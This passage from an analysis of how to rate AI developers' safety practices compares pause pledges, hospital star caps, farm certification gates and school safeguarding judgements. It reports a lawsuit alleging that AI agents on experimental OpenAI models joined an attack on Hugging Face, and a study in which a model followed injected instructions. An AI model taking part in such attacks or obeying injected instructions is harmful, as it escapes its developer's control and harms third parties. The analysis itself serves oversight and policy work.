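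A pledge to pause commits a developer to stop developing or releasing a model that reaches a danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. Stelling and colleagues treat this pledge as part of a good framework, since thresholds have little effect if a developer can cross them and continue anyway.

In July 2026, the Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

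The grades give little sign of this. The table compares the two editions, with numbers for the Winter domain scores.

| Company | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
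| Meta | D+ (1.62) | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |

Two of the four companies improved their grade for safety frameworks, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Anthropic's case is the most useful because the timing is clear. Anthropic released the weaker version of its policy in February 2026, between the Institute's evidence cutoffs for the Winter edition (November 2025) and the Summer edition (June 2026). Some of the changes at the other companies may have come before the Winter edition.

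Anthropic's overall score was almost constant (2.67 versus 2.66), even though all six of its domain grades changed. Its grades for current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance rose, while those for risk assessment and information sharing fell. The fall in risk assessment, from 3.18 to a C+, would alone have lowered the total by at least 0.08.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks could have risen for several reasons even if reviewers took the retreat into account. The simplest explanation is that its score rose only slightly. A B- starts at 2.7, just 0.05 above Anthropic's previous score, and a gain of 0.35 would have earned it a B.

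The panel also changed, with two of the eight Winter reviewers leaving and one new reviewer joining. If four people graded this domain, one of them grading a single step higher would have raised the 2.65 to a B-. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people became more generous or different people did the grading.

A change in the indicators is a weaker explanation. The Institute went from 35 indicators to 37, but both new ones, on major incidents and military use, are in the domain on current harms. The four indicators for safety frameworks stayed the same. The additions may have affected Anthropic's total, but they cannot directly account for its higher grade on safety frameworks. However, reviewers had more background material in the Summer edition, including the new American state laws, and this may have changed what they expected of a framework.

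The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic's framework became more complete in other ways. The Institute reports that five companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed and credited it for including a responsible officer, outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. A reviewer could reasonably think these improvements outweigh a weaker pledge.

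If that is what happened, the reviewers let strengths elsewhere make up for the retreat, just as a weighted total would. If the small rise came only from the panel or from rounding, the retreat still had no visible effect on the grade. In both cases, readers have to go to the reviewers' comments to learn about the retreat.

The weighting makes this likely even if reviewers take pausing seriously. Pausing is only part of the indicator on risk analysis and evaluation, which would count for 1/24 of the total if all indicators had equal weight. A company that went from an A to an F on that indicator would lose 0.17 points overall. A reviewer can give the pledge more weight, but averaging then dilutes the effect.

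Suppose an assessor had set a gate requiring a commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, and had accepted Anthropic's earlier policy as meeting it. Anthropic would have passed in Winter 2025 and failed in Summer 2026, while its total fell by 0.01. The assessor would have to base the gate on a company's current commitment, not on whether it had weakened an earlier one. Otherwise Mistral, which has no published framework, would pass because it had no pledge to weaken.

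Whether a conditional pledge is a critical failure is debatable. The Institute's reviewers object that if every company waits for its competitors, standards can fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about companies that measure risk relative to their competitors. A defender could answer that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify.

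All four companies have since made new promises, but none about pausing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they joined xAI and Nvidia in September 2026 in a voluntary agreement on internal controls, a team to oversee them, independent outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results.

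## What happened when safety regulators added or relaxed gates?

Ratings of AI developers have no gates or caps, but certifiers and regulators in other fields use them. GLOBALG.A.P., a private certifier of farms, refuses to certify a producer that fails any one of about a hundred requirements. In 2026, the American agency that rates hospitals introduced a cap on the ratings of hospitals with poor safety. Ofsted, which inspects schools and colleges in England, has dropped its overall grade but gives a separate pass-or-fail judgement on safeguarding, the protection of children and other learners from harm.

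### Three levels of requirement for farms

GLOBALG.A.P. (2025) sorts its provisions into three levels, each with its own pass mark.

| Level | Share of applicable provisions a producer must meet |
|---|---|
| Major Must | 100% |
| Minor Must | 95% |
| Recommendation | No minimum |

Every Major Must is therefore a gate. A producer can fail a few Minor Musts if it meets the rest, but following the recommendations does not make up for failing a Major or Minor Must.

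The number of Minor Musts that a producer may fail is 5% of those that apply to it, rounded down:

allowed failures = 0.05 × (all Minor Musts − Minor Musts that do not apply), rounded down

In the certifier's example, 17 of a standard's 67 Minor Musts do not apply to the farm. Five percent of the remaining 50 is 2.5, so the farm may fail two and still meet 96% of them. A third failure would lower that to 94%, and the farm would fail the standard. The certifier does not round 94.8% up to 95%.

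Rounding down makes the rule stricter for farms with few applicable provisions. A farm with 39 may fail only one, so it must pass 97.4% of them. A farm with fewer than 20 may not fail any, so all its Minor Musts become gates.

These rules can give a very different result from a total score. Suppose 100 Major Musts, 50 Minor Musts and 20 recommendations apply to two farms. The first farm meets all the Major Musts, fails two Minor Musts and ignores every recommendation. The second fails one Major Must and meets everything else. With equal weights, the first farm would score 87% and the second 99%, but only the first gets a certificate. Whether that is sensible depends on whether each Major Must is important enough to outweigh everything else.

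### Legal duties in farm certification

GLOBALG.A.P. keeps the level of a provision separate from its legal status. If a law is stricter than the standard, the farm has to meet the law's requirement on that provision. But the existence of a law does not turn a Minor Must into a Major Must, and complying with all applicable laws is not in itself a condition for certification. As the rules are written, a farm could therefore break a law covered by a Minor Must and still get its certificate, as long as it stays within the 5% allowance. The IFC's progression matrix for corporate governance, by contrast, requires compliance with national law even for the lowest level.

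Outside the checklist, a producer immediately loses the use of its certificate if a court finds that it has broken the law in a way that could damage the certifier's reputation or the standard's credibility. The loss lasts until the suspension ends, and the producer must report such a case within 24 hours. This gate protects the certifier as well as the public, but a serious offence that attracted little attention might not trigger it.

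A producer is also suspended if a government authority establishes a clear link between the producer and an outbreak of foodborne illness. The suspension lasts while the certification body, the company that audits the farm, reviews the case. GLOBALG.A.P. has removed the word "clear" in the interim version 6.1 of its rules, dated September 2026. If that wording takes effect, weaker evidence may be enough for a suspension, which would protect more consumers but also suspend more farms that had nothing to do with an outbreak.

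### More gates on a shorter list

Version 6 of GLOBALG.A.P.'s fruit and vegetable standard has a shorter checklist than version 5 but more gates. GLOBALG.A.P. also split the standard into two editions. The GFS edition meets the requirements of the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body whose recognition some buyers demand, mostly in the United States. The Smart edition is for producers whose customers do not ask for that recognition. *What's New?* (GLOBALG.A.P., 2022) gives the number of provisions at each level.

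| Edition | Major Musts | Minor Musts | Recommendations | All provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 93 | 114 | 15 | 222 |
| Version 6 Smart | 102 | 68 | 20 | 190 |
| Version 6 GFS | 117 | 54 | 20 | 191 |

Major Musts rose from 42% of the list in version 5 to 54% in the Smart edition and 61% in the GFS edition. Because there are fewer Minor Musts, a farm to which all of them apply can fail only three under the Smart edition and two under the GFS edition, down from five under version 5.

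Fourteen provisions are Major Musts in the GFS edition but Minor Musts in the Smart edition. (The GFS edition also has one Major Must that the Smart edition lacks.) A farm that fails one of the 14 cannot get a GFS certificate, but it can get a Smart certificate if it fails no more than two other Minor Musts. The certifier describes the editions as equally valid, and producers usually choose between them based on what their customers require. Whether a lapse blocks certification can therefore depend on which buyer the farm supplies.

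GLOBALG.A.P. created the Smart edition after four rounds of public consultation, with 79 online meetings on fruit and vegetables and more than 2,300 comments. It argued that some of the Initiative's requirements are irrelevant to many producers, change often and restrict how it can write its standards. Producers and retailers on its technical committees said they would rather have a choice of editions than make the whole standard less ambitious to keep the Initiative's recognition. A defender of the stricter edition could reply that buyers who see only the brand name may not know which gates a farm passed.

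These figures describe the rules, not their effect on food safety. A researcher could measure that effect by comparing contamination or outbreaks at similar farms under the two editions, though farms that grow riskier products may be more likely to need the stricter one.

In version 6.1 the certifier goes further for fish farming by dropping Minor Musts from the aquaculture standard, which leaves only Major Musts and recommendations. Auditors can no longer allow a few lapses on moderately important provisions, because failing a provision now either blocks the certificate or has no effect on it.

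### Time to correct a failure

This many gates would fail a large share of good farms if a single mistake by an auditor were final. Suppose all 102 Major Musts in the Smart edition apply to a farm that meets every one, and the auditor has a 1% chance of wrongly failing it on each. If the errors are independent, the farm has a 64% chance of at least one wrong failure. Under the same assumptions, a farm that meets all 68 Minor Musts has only about a 0.5% chance of exceeding the three failures allowed.

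The certifier reduces this problem by giving farms time to respond. After a first audit, a producer has three months to meet the requirements before it needs a complete new audit. An already certified producer gets up to 28 days. If it misses that deadline, the certification body suspends the certificate and can allow up to 12 more months for corrections before cancelling the contract. A producer whose contract is cancelled cannot return for at least 12 months.

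During this time a farm can supply missing evidence as well as correct a real failure. A committee at the certification body can also overrule the auditor's findings. A farm that was wrongly failed may therefore keep its certificate after some extra paperwork. However, a farm with a real failure can keep selling certified produce for up to four weeks.

GLOBALG.A.P. makes an exception for serious threats to food safety, workers, the environment or animal welfare, which lead to immediate suspension. For less serious failures, the certification body can shorten the 28-day deadline according to how critical the problem is. All Major Musts count equally when a farm applies for a certificate, but the certification body can use the deadlines to treat a contaminated water supply more urgently than a missing record.

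### A safety cap for American hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, gives hospitals between one and five stars. It wants patients to have a simple summary of many separate quality measures. As CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) explains, the 2026 rating uses 52 measures in five groups:

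| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% |
| Safety of care | 22% |
| Readmission | 22% |
| Patient experience | 22% |
| Timely and effective care | 12% |

Analysts put the measures on a common scale, average a hospital's scores within each group, and combine the group scores in a weighted total. To be rated, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. CMS compares hospitals that have enough measures in the same number of groups, and a clustering algorithm sorts their totals into five bands of similar scores. Hospitals in the top band get five stars.

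The safety group has eight measures, so each is worth 2.75% of the total if a hospital reports them all. A hospital that is one unit below average on safety loses 0.22 from its total. It can make up the loss by being 0.28 units above average on the other four groups (0.22/0.78). Raising the weight of safety to 30% would increase the lead it needs to 0.43 units, but a hospital with very good results in the other groups could still get five stars.

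CMS considered it an acute problem that hospitals could get the highest rating while being among the worst quarter for safety. In November 2025, after about three years of consulting hospitals and other interested parties, it adopted a change in two stages. Both apply to hospitals in the lowest quarter on safety that have at least three safety measures. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS) and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) sets out the effects:

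| Stars before the safety adjustment | 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2027 rule replaces the 2026 cap of four stars with a one-star reduction, so no hospital will drop from five stars to three.

### How many hospitals lost a star?

In 2026, CMS's cap lowered the ratings of 15 of the 3,203 hospitals that received stars, or 0.5%. Those 15 would otherwise have joined the 385 hospitals that got five stars, so the cap affected about one in 27 of the hospitals that would have had the top rating without it.

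The weighted total alone kept most hospitals with poor safety out of the five-star band, but the cap was needed to exclude them all. CMS figures imply that 2,359 rated hospitals had at least three safety measures. If the lowest quarter for safety was drawn from these, it contained about 590 hospitals, of which only 15 (2.5%) had totals in the five-star band, compared with about 12% of all rated hospitals.

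The reduction planned for 2027 will affect far more hospitals than the cap. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimates based on 2024 data. Of 2,847 hospitals, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14, and the reduction would have lowered the ratings of 459, or 16%. The 2026 figures suggest a similar number. Roughly 590 hospitals were in the lowest quarter, and at most 204 of them had only one star and so could not be rated lower. The reduction would therefore have affected between 386 and 590 hospitals.

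CMS wants the wider rule because the cap does not affect hospitals with poor safety that have four stars or fewer. Under the cap, a four-star hospital may have good safety and good results in other areas, or poor safety and either excellent or fairly good results in other areas. From 2027, hospitals with poor safety and fairly good results in other areas will have three stars. Those with poor safety and excellent results in other areas will still have four, so patients will not be able to tell them from hospitals with good safety by the stars alone.

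The 2027 rule also works more like a fixed deduction than a gate, much as the ASEAN scorecard deducts points for a breach. A hospital in the top band with the worst safety score in the country will keep four stars and still rank above a three-star hospital with good safety. A hospital just inside the lowest quarter for safety will lose the same single star. If some safety results are bad enough to count as a critical failure, CMS would need a lower threshold and a tighter cap for them.

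### Objections to the hospital rule

One objection to the new rule is that its threshold is relative. It penalizes hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety, so the same number would lose a star whether every hospital halved its infections or safety became worse everywhere. CMS accurately describes the lowest quarter as indicating poor performance relative to other hospitals, but a patient may take the penalty to mean that the hospital is dangerous.

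A relative threshold suits a rating meant to help patients choose among hospitals. It also means CMS doesn't have to decide what level of safety is acceptable, though it would need to before using the rating to close a hospital or stop paying it.

A hospital can also land in the lowest quarter through a few unlucky results. CMS requires at least three safety measures so that a penalty is based on reliable evidence about several aspects of safety. Suppose a hospital's true safety is average, the lowest quarter begins 0.4 units below average, and each measure has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The hospital's chance of landing in the lowest quarter by mistake is 31% with one measure, 19% with three and 8% with all eight. The minimum therefore removes the least reliable cases, but hospitals with only three measures are still more likely to land in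 the lowest quarter by chance than hospitals with eight.

The three-measure minimum also exempts many hospitals from the cap. In 2026, 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals (26%) had fewer than three safety measures. Most of these were among the 749 hospitals that had enough measures in four of the five areas. Only 48 of those 749 had three or more safety measures, but 86 got five stars, so at least 38 five-star hospitals had too little safety data for the cap to apply.

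If a hospital has no results for any safety measure, CMS spreads the safety weight over the other groups of measures. Mortality, for example, then counts for 28% instead of 22%. Patients may see five stars and assume the hospital is safe, when the rating contains no information about safety. CMS says that insufficient data should not affect a rating positively or negatively. That is fair to hospitals, since they generally cannot choose which measures to report and a small one may treat too few patients for a reliable score. But patients would be better informed if the stars came with a note that safety was not scored.

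CMS does not plan to mark capped hospitals on its public website or in the reports it sends to hospitals. To learn whether the cap affected it, a hospital has to compare its total score with the published range for five stars. A patient who sees a capped hospital's four stars will not learn that poor safety was the reason. CMS could add a short note, like the coloured warnings that Bottarelli and colleagues use, without changing any hospital's rating.

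### Safeguarding without an overall grade

Ofsted stopped giving a single overall grade in November 2025, the same month that CMS decided to give safety more influence on its single rating. Under Ofsted's *Education inspection framework*, in use since then, inspectors grade different areas of a provider's work on a five-point scale and judge safeguarding separately as "met" or "not met".

The change was part of a larger reform. In 2024, after a public consultation called the Big Listen, Ofsted set out 132 actions to change its work and committed to revising its inspection framework and introducing report cards. It wanted to reset its relationship with the people it inspects and work with them more collaboratively, while putting disadvantaged and vulnerable children first.

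Without an overall grade, inspectors do not have to decide how far a safeguarding failure should lower the result for teaching or leadership. Good teaching also cannot offset the failure, because inspectors do not combine the two. A parent can treat "not met" as a reason to reject a college and still see which parts of its work are good. The college also gets a more precise description of its problem than a low overall grade would give.

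The disadvantage is that readers have to combine the results themselves, and some may average them, as Alaga and colleagues expected with grades for AI safety frameworks. The different scale for safeguarding may make this less likely, since there is no obvious way to average "not met" with a grade on a five-point scale. But a parent will find it harder to rank several colleges than a patient will to rank hospitals by their stars.

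With a two-way judgement, inspectors also have to choose between "met" and "not met" when a provider's arrangements are mostly sound but have some weaknesses, although they can describe the weaknesses in words. A middling grade on a five-point scale would give more information about the provider but would leave parents unsure whether its safeguarding was acceptable.

### Incentives near a cut-off

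A cut-off gives people a reason to do just enough to pass. A farm with 50 applicable Minor Musts and six failures has to correct only four, because it is allowed two. Its manager has a reason to correct the four cheapest and leave the two most expensive, even if those matter most for safety. Farms have no such choice with Major Musts, which is a good reason to put the most important provisions at that level.

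The farm could also argue that a provision does not apply. A farm that fails four of 61 applicable Minor Musts is one failure over its limit of three. If the auditor agrees that one of the four does not apply, the farm has three failures out of 60 and passes. Such exclusions are often right. For example, a farm that uses only rainwater does not need to meet provisions on irrigation systems. GLOBALG.A.P. requires producers to record evidence for every Major or Minor Must they mark as not applicable, so that auditors can check these claims.

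Auditors have an incentive to be lenient, because farms choose and pay their certification bodies and a body known for strictness could lose customers. The incentive is strongest when one more failure would make a farm lose its certificate, because a little leniency then changes the outcome. The certifier's rules prevent a producer under sanction from moving to another certification body until it has solved the problem, but otherwise a producer can choose a more lenient body before its next audit.

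Farms also usually know when the auditor is coming. A certified producer has a 10% chance each year of an unannounced audit, and so a 35% chance of having none in ten years. Even an unannounced audit can come with up to 48 hours' notice, and a producer can name up to 15 days when it is unavailable. Producers under the GFS edition get no notice of an unannounced visit. Notice weakens some gates more than others, because two days may be enough to clean a packing room or complete missing records but are too short to build a safe water supply.

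The certifier could look for signs of both problems in its own data, because audit reports record the percentage of provisions met at each level. If farms and auditors ignored the cut-off, the number of farms would change smoothly as the number of failures rose. A large group of farms exactly at the limit, with very few just beyond it, would suggest that farms or auditors were responding to the cut-off. Either honest corrections or lenient audits could produce that pattern. Comparing auditors who visit similar farms, or announced audits with unannounced ones, would help distinguish them.

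Hospitals will find it harder to aim for the CMS threshold because it depends on the results of all the other hospitals, so no hospital can know in advance exactly how much it needs to improve. From 2027, a hospital slightly below the threshold can gain a whole star from a small improvement in safety, while one far below it might improve a great deal and still lose the star. The second hospital still gets some credit for improving, because safety remains 22% of its total score, whereas a farm gets no partial credit for meeting 101 of 102 Major Musts.

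## Which provisions should be gates?

Every gate adds to the risk of failing a good company by mistake, so an assessor of AI developers should use only a few. It is better to gate the provisions whose breach could cause severe or irreversible harm, whether or not a law requires them, than to gate every legal duty. The assessor should still report breaches of law separately.

### Legal status or severity?

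The argument for gating legal duties is that legislators have a legitimacy that a rating organisation lacks. They are elected, they publish their laws, and the same text applies to every company within scope. A rating organisation that gates only what the law requires does not have to defend its own view of which risks matter most.

| Kind of provision | Example | Gate if legal status decides? | Gate if severity decides? |
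|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory and critical | Warning an authority within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory and minor | Listing the languages a model supports | Yes | No |
| Voluntary and critical | Securing model weights well enough to prevent theft | No | Yes |
| Voluntary and minor | Answering a rating organisation's survey | No | No |

Both principles make the 24-hour warning, which SB 53 requires, a gate, and neither makes the survey one. They differ on the list of languages and the security of model weights, and legal status gives the worse answer on both. Under that principle, a developer fails for omitting the list but passes if it leaves a dangerous model open to theft, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of security.

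Gating minor duties would also fail many compliant developers by mistake. SB 53 requires seven items in every transparency report and four more from large developers. If all 11 were gates, and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly marked as failed, about 10% of compliant large developers would fail.

The law also treats developers differently. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue of $510 million must publish a safety framework, but one with $490 million need not, however dangerous its model. Legal requirements also change as legislators bargain. An earlier draft of the Act required yearly outside audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final text does not. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. These changes did not make any model safer, but an assessor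 who relied on the law would have had to drop or weaken a gate each time.

People disagree about which failures are severe, so an assessor who uses severity to choose gates can borrow a public definition from the same Act. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or evade control. The assessor can then ask whether failing a provision would make such an incident much more likely.

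One forgotten item is weak evidence that a company will ignore its large duties, and the assessor can usually check those duties directly. Repeated breaches are worth investigating because a company that ignores small duties may ignore large ones too, but this is a weak argument for legal gates.

### What can a private rater decide?

As critics of private ratings point out, a rating organisation is not a court and cannot decide whether a company has broken the law. A dispute about OpenAI illustrates this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each kind of risk is supposed to get a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

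The Midas Project, an advocacy group, alleges that OpenAI published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays a Fortune report. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under another internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks. The Midas Project points out that this policy has no separate assessment for loss of control.

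A rater can check whether the levels appear in OpenAI's documents, but whether their absence breaks SB 53 depends on what OpenAI promised and how a court reads the Act. The rater should therefore report whether the levels appear and whether a breach has been alleged, admitted or proven in court, without judging whether OpenAI broke the law.

Rulings may be rare, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance. An assessor who gated only proven breaches might therefore pass almost everyone.

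A gate in a rating is not a legal duty, because a company that fails it loses a grade or a label but remains free to operate. Critics still object that private raters have no mandate to invent duties. However, the California Legislature did not claim to list everything that matters in SB 53, where it wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The critics' objection becomes much stronger if a government or a major buyer makes the rating a condition of doing business, because the rater's choices then bind companies that never agreed to them. A rater with that much power should publish its thresholds in advance, consult the companies and hear appeals.

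### When breaking a promise breaks the law

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework enforceable, even if it started as a voluntary promise. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow it. Two developers with similar models can therefore have different legal duties because one promised more in its framework.

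A developer is bound by a promise only while it remains in the developer's framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. On that wording, it could drop a promise, release a model that would have broken it, and explain the change up to 30 days later. A court might read the Act more strictly.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to pause "as appropriate". The number of violations is also uncertain. If a court accepted the Midas Project's account, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if each model counted as one violation,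 or $12 million if each missing risk level did.

California can also use broader laws. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

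In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Until the court rules, a rater should list the alleged breaches as pending. But OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, so a rater can already use it as evidence of how well the company contained its models.

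### Why the share of promises kept is a poor score

Scoring each company by the share of its promises that it keeps can reward companies for promising little. An assessor might choose this rule because SB 53 punishes broken promises. Suppose Company P makes two weak promises and keeps both, while Company Q makes ten strong ones and keeps nine. P gets 100% and Q gets 90%, although Q does far more for safety.

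Q could raise its score to 100% by deleting the promise it broke, without making anyone safer. It could also raise its score by splitting an easy promise into several smaller ones. And Q would score 90% whichever promise it broke, so a company that failed to secure its model would get the same score as one that published a document late.

Legal risk also encourages weak promises. If a company has an independent 5% chance of breaking each promise in a year, it has a 40% chance of breaking at least one of ten, but only a 10% chance of breaking at least one of two. The fines are probably too small to matter much, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may deter ambitious promises more.

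The remedy is to score every company against the same list of practices:

C = w_1 s_1 k_1 + w_2 s_2 k_2 + … + w_n s_n k_n

Here w_i is the weight of practice i, s_i is the strength of the company's promise from 0 to 1, and k_i is 1 if the company keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. A missing promise has a strength of 0. Suppose the standard has ten equally weighted practices, P's two weak promises have a strength of 0.25 each, and Q's ten have a strength of 1 each.

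| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 2 | 10 |
| Promises kept | 2 | 9 |
| Share of promises kept | 100% | 90% |
| Score against the common standard | 5% | 90% |

Even with full credit for its two promises, P would get only 20%. SaferAI's 65 criteria are a common standard of this kind, but they apply to written commitments, so an assessor would still need evidence of what each company does.

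A common standard can also be wrong. A developer may have found a better method than the one on the list, so the assessor should describe the result a practice must achieve and accept any method that achieves it. The assessor should still report broken promises separately, because they show how far outsiders can trust a company's other promises.

### Four tests for a gate

A provision should be a gate if it passes four tests:

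- **Severity.** Failing the provision could contribute substantially to severe or irreversible harm.
- **No adequate substitute.** No other safeguard would prevent the same harm.
- **A verifiable threshold.** An assessor can determine, with few errors, whether a company meets a stated minimum.
- **Feasibility.** A competent company can meet the minimum now, and somebody qualified is available to check.

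A provision that fails the severity test can go into the weighted score. If an adequate substitute exists, the assessor can require either safeguard. If outsiders cannot verify the threshold, they should report the result as unknown and press for access.

The feasibility test is the most open to abuse, because a company can call any expensive safeguard impossible. Stelling and colleagues suggest that when one company adopts a practice, its competitors can less easily call it impractical, which provides a useful check. Feasibility matters less when a regulator decides whether to permit something. If nobody can yet make a certain model safe, the regulator may have good reason to refuse everyone.

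| Provision | Severity | No adequate substitute | Verifiable threshold | Feasibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Indirect | No, a regulator could review it privately | Yes | Yes | Not a gate |
| Dangerous-capability testing before release | High | Mostly | Partly | Yes, for basic tests | Gate on completing named tests |
| Security of model weights | High | Yes, for closed models | Only with inside access | Partly | Gate for a regulator or auditor |
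| Independent audit | Indirect | Partly | Yes, if independence has a definition | Not yet everywhere | Later gate |

**Published framework.** Publishing a framework helps outsiders judge a company but does not itself prevent theft or attacks. A gate on publication would fail the four companies in the AI Safety Index that have not published a framework, but would pass a company with a vague one. Where the law requires publication, a missing framework belongs among the legal findings.

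**Dangerous-capability testing.** A developer that releases a model without testing it may discover too late that it helps people build weapons. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them. A developer could instead assume that the model is dangerous and apply the strictest safeguards, and one that does so should also pass the gate.

A test protects people only if the developer acts on the result. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing thresholds, so that when a model reaches a certain level of capability, the developer's safeguards must reach a corresponding level. The Future of Life Institute criticises xAI for having no procedure that links a breach of its thresholds to its release decisions. A good gate would therefore require both the tests and the safeguards that their results call for.

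The Hugging Face attack also shows that a gate at release can come too late, since the models involved were still experimental. The assessor needs an earlier containment gate that a developer must pass before letting a capable model act on its own, even in a test.

**Security of model weights.** The severity is high because nobody can reliably recover every copy of a stolen model, and most other safeguards stop working once a thief has the weights. Some basic protections are clearly feasible, but a company may be unable to stop the most capable states, so the assessor should name the kind of attacker the company must be able to resist. The gate makes no sense for developers that publish their weights. Their decision to publish needs a stricter test instead.

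**Independent audit.** An audit detects failures but does not itself prevent them. It matters because the evidence for other gates may otherwise rest on the company's word. To test independence, the assessor can use the Institute's 2026 survey questions about financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependence between companies and their evaluators.

Auditors may be scarce. California's abandoned audit requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, while Illinois plans to start in 2028. The California requirement would also have had auditors check whether each developer followed its own protocols. A company with weak protocols could easily pass that audit, so auditors need a common standard as much as raters do.

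### When the evidence is secret

Suppose an assessor uses five equally weighted provisions and a pass mark of 0.75. A developer averages 0.8 on four of them but keeps its security arrangements secret.

| Treatment of the secret provision | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | 0.64 | Fail |
| Exclude it | 0.80 | Pass |
| Report it as unknown | Between 0.64 and 0.84 | Undecided |

Exclusion is the worst choice for a critical provision. It rewards a developer for withholding information about any provision on which it would score below its own average, and it lets a developer with an unsecured model pass.

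Counting secrecy as failure gives companies a strong reason to disclose, but some have good reasons not to. A detailed description of a security system could help a thief. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full text for five years, including evidence that a rater cannot see.

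Other evidence never becomes public in a usable form. The Act exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, a state agency will publish yearly summaries that don't name companies. A rater who knows of no incident reports from a company cannot tell whether the company had no incidents, reported them confidentially, or broke the law by not reporting them.

Even California's Attorney General has had difficulty getting information from OpenAI. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena in September 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the full scope of the problem is unknown because the company has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

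The assessor should therefore report "unknown" and give the reason. A company that lets a trusted auditor inspect its security, and publishes only the auditor's conclusion, can get a "met". A company that gives a specific reason for secrecy but allows no inspection remains "unknown". So does a company that ignores the question, though readers should trust it less.

Replacing the missing evidence with something easier to find can mislead readers. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess how companies protect their model weights, so it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. A company could carefully measure its model's hacking ability but protect the model's weights poorly.

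### AI proposals with exclusion criteria

Some recent proposals for choosing or approving AI systems already combine gates with scores. Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026), in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, designed a method for organisations that want to choose a language model for software development. It has five exclusion criteria, which the researchers derived from regulations and standards:

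- public technical documentation
- human oversight
- resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to the model
- no retraining on users' inputs
- control over where data goes, as Brazilian law requires.

Models that meet all five can be compared on a weighted score. The researchers rate five areas from 1 to 5, average them with weights of 25%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 15%, and double the result. The lowest possible score is therefore 2, although they describe the scale as running from 1 to 10.

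In a pilot with 20 security scenarios, a commercial cloud model scored 8.72 and a local open-source model scored 7.13. The method disqualified both, so an organisation that applied it strictly would have had no model to use. The cloud model processed data in Europe without an explicit finding that this was adequate under Brazilian law, and the local model followed injected instructions in one scenario.

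Quintino and colleagues argue that, without the exclusion criteria, a buyer might have chosen the local model for its score of 7.13, but a buyer who relied on the weighted score alone would have chosen the cloud model, which scored higher. The pilot shows more clearly that legal gates depend on the buyer, since an organisation without Brazilian users' data might have no reason to exclude the cloud model.

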